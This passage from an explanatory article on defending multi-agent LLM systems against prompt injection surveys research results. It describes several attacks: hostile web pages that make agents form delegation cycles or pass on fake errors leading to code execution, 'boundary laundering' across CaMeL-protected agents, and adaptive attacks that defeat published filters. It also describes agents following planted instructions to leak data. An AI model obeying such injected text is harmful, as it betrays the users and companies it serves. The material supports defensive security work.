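Malla and Siby also built an attack that is impossible against a single agent. One hostile site asked the visiting agent for its role and told it to involve another agent. A second site then told that other agent to hand the task back to the agent with the reported role. The two delegations formed a cycle in the graph, and the run crashed. This happened in 83 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2, 69 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and 50 per cent with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 revealed its role in most runs but never completed the cycle.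 A crash does far less harm than a reverse shell, but the attacker again determined which agent acted next.

Other studies confirm that the arrangement of the agents matters, but they do not find one that is always safer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that a Qwen model carried out 17 per cent of harmful browser tasks when working alone and 36 per cent when working in a team with a central supervisor. In those tests the harmful request came from the user. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the arrangement changed attack success by a factor of up to 3.8. A central supervisor was the riskiest arrangement in one set of tests and the safest multi-agent arrangement in two others.

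### Fourteen attacks on six roles

These studies mostly measure whether a whole system failed. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead gives success rates for attacks on particular agents. Paul and Nandy built a system for analysing financial documents, with a supervisor and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and final output. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

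| Target | Where the hostile text was | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The user's message | 16–22% |
| Supervisor | Agents' messages, or attacks on how it coordinates them | 24–32% |
| Any agent | Another agent's message | 34–36% |
| Analysis agent | Unexpected fields in a tool's output | 38% |
| Supervisor or code agent | A tool's description | 42% |
| Code agent | Another service's reply | 44% |
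| Retrieval agent | A document | 48% |

Attacks through tools and their outputs succeeded 43 per cent of the time on average, more than twice the 19 per cent for attacks typed by a user. This is some of the most direct evidence that back-end agents are easier to attack than the part that reads the user's message. The paper nonetheless calls the supervisor the most vulnerable agent, based on how many kinds of attack were aimed at each agent (eight for the supervisor in the text, nine in the table) rather than how often they worked.

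The rates come from three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Paul and Nandy report only the highest rate for each attack, so a system built on one of these models might have a lower rate. They give no separate rates for the compliance and output agents. They also count anything from a corrupted analysis to stolen data as a success, so their 48 per cent is not comparable with the 58 per cent for a reverse shell under Magentic-One.

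Four added defences reduced the overall rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent against a fixed set of attack texts. One of them cryptographically signs every message between agents. This stops an outsider from forging a message, but a deceived web agent would sign the attacker's false error as its own. To catch this, the receiving agent would also have to use the attached record of where the content came from.

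### The five questions for a team of agents

The answers refer to the AutoGen systems that Triedman and colleagues tested.

| Question | Web agent | Supervisor | Code-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | That of anyone who wrote a page it opens | The user's, and the agents' reports, including text from pages | The other agents', including code from the attacker |
| What can it decide? | What to report about a page | Which agent acts next | Whether to run the code it receives |
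| Which rights does it hold? | To open web pages | To give the agents work | Those of the environment in which it runs code |
| What is the worst result? | It passes on a false error as if it were real | It steers the attacker's program to the code-running agent | The attacker takes control of that environment |
| What stops it? | Labelling everything from a page as untrusted, including apparent errors | A rule that text from a page cannot lead to running code | Approval before any code runs, and an environment without secrets or outgoing connections |

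Many of these systems run code in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. In the lamp shop, a container would keep the attacker away from the employee's other files, but he could still take any emails, passwords or customer records that the assistant needed inside it. Human approval is more likely to stop the attack here than in Claude Code, because an employee who only wanted a summary of a forum page would not expect a request to run a program.

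## Designs that separate reading untrusted text from using tools

In the Cornell Tech experiment, the false error on a web page did no harm until it influenced an agent that could run code. Some developers try to prevent untrusted text from influencing such agents' actions, instead of training a model to recognise hostile text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

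### A router that only picks an action

In the simplest design, the action selector, a model reads the request and picks an action from a fixed list. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends the result straight to the user, so the model never reads it.

The lamp shop's list might contain four actions: show recent orders, start a refund, link to the password settings, and fetch an employee. When the customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, the model outputs only the word "refund". The shop's software identifies her from her login, shows her the orders that qualify and lets her click on order 4417. It then looks up the £40 price and refunds it to the card she paid with. Adding a claim that the shop now refunds double would have no effect, because the refund action does not accept an amount.

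The fraudster's delivery note fails too. When the employee asks which orders have delivery problems, the model picks a search for parcels that the courier has marked late or damaged. The software displays the list, perhaps with the notes, but no model reads it.

A router of this kind is a real security boundary if four conditions hold:

- The software rejects any output that is not on the list.
- The router passes on the name of an action and none of the user's words. Bedrock's router forwarded the attacker's text to an agent, which could then follow it.
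- Details such as the customer number come from the login or the shop's own records.
- Every action on the list is safe for everyone who can reach the router.

The last condition matters because an attacker may still control the choice. Someone could get the router to pick "refund" for a question about bulbs, but they would then see only their own orders.

This design is less flexible because the model doesn't read the results of its actions, so it cannot explain them or use them to choose the next step. It would miss a complaint that appears only in a delivery note. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the design to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one that is similar enough. The chatbot wrongly turns away any customer whose request the developers did not foresee. But a filter that only checks whether a message is about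 furniture is easier to fool, because an attacker can combine a furniture question with an unrelated one.

### Reading without choosing the tools

Other designs let a model read outside text but limit the actions it can take afterward. In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. Suppose the employee asks for today's delivery list to be emailed to the courier. The plan has two steps, reading the list and sending the email, so a hostile note in the list cannot add a refund. The note can still change the text of the email, because the plan fixes which tools the model calls but not all the content it passes to them.

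A stricter design, map-reduce, suits the employee's question about delivery problems. The shop runs a separate model without tools on each note and accepts only a yes or no on whether the note reports a problem. Ordinary software collects the answers into a list of orders with problems. At worst, the fraudster's note can put his own order on the list or keep it off.

### CaMeL: a planner, a reader and an interpreter

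The programmer Simon Willison proposed a more general design, the dual-model pattern, in 2023. A planner model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A reader model processes that text and has no tools. The system stores the reader's answers in named variables, and the planner sees only the names. This closes the gap that made SearchGPT's isolation fail in ChatGPT, where the front-end model read SearchGPT's reports.

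In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues turned the pattern into a system called CaMeL. Its planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the origin of every value. If a lamp shop employee asks for a refund on order 4417 provided the customer's note reports damage, the program could look like this:

```
order = look_up_order(4417)
damaged = reader("Does this note report damage? Answer yes or no.", order.note)
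if damaged == "yes":
    refund(order=4417, amount=order.price)
```

The system then works in five steps:

1. The planner receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the program before any tool has run.
2. The interpreter looks up the order and labels each value with its source. The price came from the shop's catalogue and the note from the customer.
3. The interpreter gives the note to the reader. The answer keeps the note's label, because it depends on the note.
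4. The interpreter continues to the refund only if the answer is yes.
5. Before calling the refund tool, the interpreter checks the arguments against the shop's security policy. The policy might require an order number from an employee and an amount from the catalogue. Both conditions hold here, so the refund goes through.

If the note contains an order to pay £400 to another card, the reader may well follow it, but the program won't act on such an answer. At worst, the reader answers yes and the fraudster gets £40 for an undamaged lamp. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can influence which branch of the plan runs but cannot add one.

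The underlying property is called control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. This property does not protect the values inside the plan. If the program took an email address from the note, the fraudster would choose the recipient, and only a policy could stop the email.

CaMeL's existing software can mislabel where data came from, so the Frontier Model Forum's statement that it always identifies the exact origin of each piece of data is slightly too strong. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this gap, which was first identified in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Suppose a program sets the refund to £40 and then lowers it to £0 if the note reports no damage. If the note does report damage, the refund stays at £40. That amount depends on the note, but the interpreter may still label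 it trusted because the line that would have changed it never ran.

The separation also fails when the user asks the agent to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two tests, run without security policies, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tool ran. CaMeL's threat model excludes a similar case, in which a document directs a payment. If the user has said to pay whatever bill the file contains, software can't easily tell a real invoice from a fraudulent one.

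### How many ordinary tasks still get done

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers three of its four sets of tasks with and without protection. By the likeliest reading of its results, CaMeL had these effects:

| Model | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without protection | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
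|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

The attack figures are for a fixed set of injections, and the completion figures are for runs without an attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The comparison favours the paper's own design, which completed 59.

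Part of the loss may come from the benchmark, AgentDojo. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs the output format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results, as the original CaMeL evaluation also did.

With this information added, the researchers tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial equipment in which a supervisor passes work to four agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Models that plan better seem to lose less, though one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

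Most of the failures came from having to plan first. If a look-up shows that order 4417 was really two parcels, for example, an ordinary agent would then check the second one. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already covers that possibility. In a subtler failure, an agent could not find the data another agent had requested, so it returned data for a nearby date or machine, and the program, which was already written, continued without accounting for the substitution.

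The amount of extra computing depends on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a screen. Its version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fides, a related system, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. The study also found that a fake cookie banner could mislead the protected agent, and that an added two-model check struggled to tell fake banners from real ones.

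### Protection that ends at the next agent

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this is not enough to protect a team of agents. They applied CaMeL separately to a supervisor, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2 and without security policies. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

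The database agent and the supervisor correctly kept the hostile text in a variable that their planners never saw. But the supervisor's program then inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner read the whole message as a request from its user and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Like the false error in the Cornell Tech experiment, the text gained authority by passing through a trusted agent.

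They also prove that the problem is general. The proof assumes a hierarchy of at least two agents in which some tool returns untrusted text, and in which the agents are flexible enough to pass any tool's result to any other tool. The agent with that tool has either an agent below it or one above it. If there is one below, some request will make it put the tool's result into the lower agent's instructions. If there is one above, some request will make the upper agent send the result back down as a new instruction. In both cases untrusted text affects a plan, so the whole system lacks control-flow integrity. The proof shows that such a request exists, but does not establish how common such requests are.

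The proposed multi-CaMeL design splits every message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving planner and must not depend on any tool's output. The data goes in labelled variables that the planner cannot read. For example, the sending agent would write "send the provided text to the provided recipient" and attach the text and the recipient as variables.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model:

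| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. Moving to multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points. The design so far covers only hierarchies in which each agent has a single superior, so agents that exchange messages freely or share a memory would need additional protections.

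These tests ran without security policies, and other attacks succeed more often without them. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which promotes its own design, reports that 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against CaMeL with policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful.

### Fixing in advance which agents may call which

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues, including two of the researchers from the Cornell Tech experiment, proposed a defence called ControlValve. It fixes in advance a graph of which agents may call which, and the system must then follow it.

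Such a graph has to be specific to the task, because a single graph for the whole system would have permitted all seven steps of the AutoGen run. The user in that run had only asked for a report on a web page. A graph for that request would include only the web agent, so the coding agent's first turn would have violated it.

If the user had asked for a chart of the figures on the page, the graph would have needed to include the coding agent and the code-running agent. The attacker's program could then have passed through permitted connections. A graph controls which agent acts next, while multi-CaMeL also controls what that agent reads as an instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) borrows from ControlValve the idea of stricter constraints on how the planner may write the graph, which would matter because a graph that permits too many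 connections offers no protection.

A fixed graph also needs a rule for refusals. In the CrewAI runs, a supervisor ordered an agent to run code that the agent had recognised as malicious. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, addresses this case by requiring the software to check permissions again at every handoff and to stop or escalate after a denial. It also forbids agents from looking for another route to the same action.

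### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who does not want to rebuild an agent can start with a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

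An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" but also covers the fraudulent refund, because the third property includes any change to a system.

The lamp shop's orders agent has all three properties, since it reads delivery notes, can use the payment account and issues refunds. The shop could remove any one of them. For the employee's assistant, the shop could strip the notes from the order records, leaving only text it wrote. This would not work in the customer chat, where every message is untrusted. Without access to orders and payments, the chat agent could only answer general questions. The practical choice is to let the agent prepare a refund and have an employee approve it.

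Meta recommends the same compromise for a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private details. The user confirms each booking, and the assistant may visit only URLs that come from trusted sources, not URLs it builds itself.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It treats a key that can only return £40 to the original card the same as one that can send any sum to any account, so it cannot replace least privilege, as Meta acknowledges. The rule also applies only within a session, while saved text can carry over into later ones. The false memory saved in one ChatGPT conversation caused ChatGPT to leak data in later conversations. A developer who follows the rule should therefore treat any memory derived from outside text as untrusted input when a new session loads it.

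### Filters against attackers who adapt

All these designs give something up, so a filter that reliably caught hostile text would be preferable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences to see whether any was that reliable. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them, usually against a fixed list of known attacks.

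The researchers used an adaptive attack, in which software generated hostile texts, scored how well each one worked and used the best ones to write new versions. Four of the defences were filters. With the filter's confidence score as feedback, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also have blocked many real notes.

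Other kinds of defence did no better. Two prompt-based methods for keeping the model on the user's task let through as little as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but over 95 per cent of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together defeated every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

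These tests measure what a determined attacker can do with ample computing power and, against the filters, access to a score that real products need not reveal. The lamp shop's fraudster sees only whether his refund arrives, so Bedrock's guardrail could stop him more often than these rates suggest, but he can also keep trying. The 12 defences did not include a design like CaMeL. Five of CaMeL's ten designers took part in the study, so they had some interest in showing that the alternatives fail, though whether an attack worked is a matter of fact.

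Newer models are much harder to fool, even without a filter. *AutoDojo* generates fresh attacks, which succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7 per cent against GPT-5.4-mini and 52.4 per cent against the older GPT-4o-mini. Against both newer models, the fresh attacks succeeded more often than the fixed ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score in their own test doesn't mean it is immune, because attackers had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition published in March 2026.

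### Approvals, policies and the case for layers

Requiring a person to approve actions seems to preserve flexibility, since the agent can propose anything, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. This fits the low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. In their example of an agent that answers questions from a company's databases, the number of approvals rises with the number of questions, the attempts the agent makes at each, and the databases it consults. Even an attentive person can miss an attack that hides data in an email as invisible characters.

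The Frontier Model Forum adds that checking every output is impractical when several agents work in parallel, and that approvals that people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". It suggests that people might review only consequential or doubtful actions while routine steps run automatically. For example, an employee of the shop would then have to approve a refund above £100, but not a change of delivery date.

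With CaMeL, someone has to decide where that line goes for every tool. The shop would have to specify who may supply a refund amount, which addresses may receive an order history and whether a voucher code may appear in an email. A rule that is too strict blocks real customers, while one that is too loose lets the fraudster through. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out policies partly because any set they chose would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. A company with unwritten refund rules will have to write them down before an interpreter can enforce them.

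The Frontier Model Forum argues for combining deterministic and probabilistic controls. Deterministic controls, such as sandboxes, limits on tools and CaMeL's interpreter, apply the same rule whatever the model has read. Probabilistic controls, such as filters and safety training, lower the chance that an attack succeeds. The Forum favors using both because deterministic controls alone may reduce usefulness too much, and the results for CaMeL support this.

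Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, an employee misses 20 per cent, and their failures are independent, both miss only 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2). But a text that looks like an ordinary office note is likely to get past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined. A cap on the payment key is a better second layer because it does not depend on how the text looks. The filter reduces the number of attempts that reach the agent, and the cap limits how much money is lost each time one succeeds.

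### The five questions for separated designs

| Question | Action selector | CaMeL's planner | CaMeL's reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | The user's | The user's | That of anyone who wrote the text it processes |
| What can it decide? | Which listed action runs | Which tools may run, in what order and on what conditions | The answer to the planner's question |
| Which rights does it hold? | To start the listed actions | To request tools through the interpreter | None |
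| What is the worst result? | An action nobody wanted, from the list | A harmful plan, if the user is the attacker | A false answer that leads to the wrong branch or spoils a value |
| What stops it? | A list with only safe actions, and details taken from the login | The interpreter's policy, and limits on the tools | Narrow answer formats, and rules on where its answers may go |

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest, so it would have planned actions for the false support ticket in Unit 42's test just as it would for a real one. An action selector suits the customer chat better because it remains safe when the user is the attacker. The shop could reserve CaMeL for its employees, since it trusts their requests and they need an assistant that can read delivery notes.
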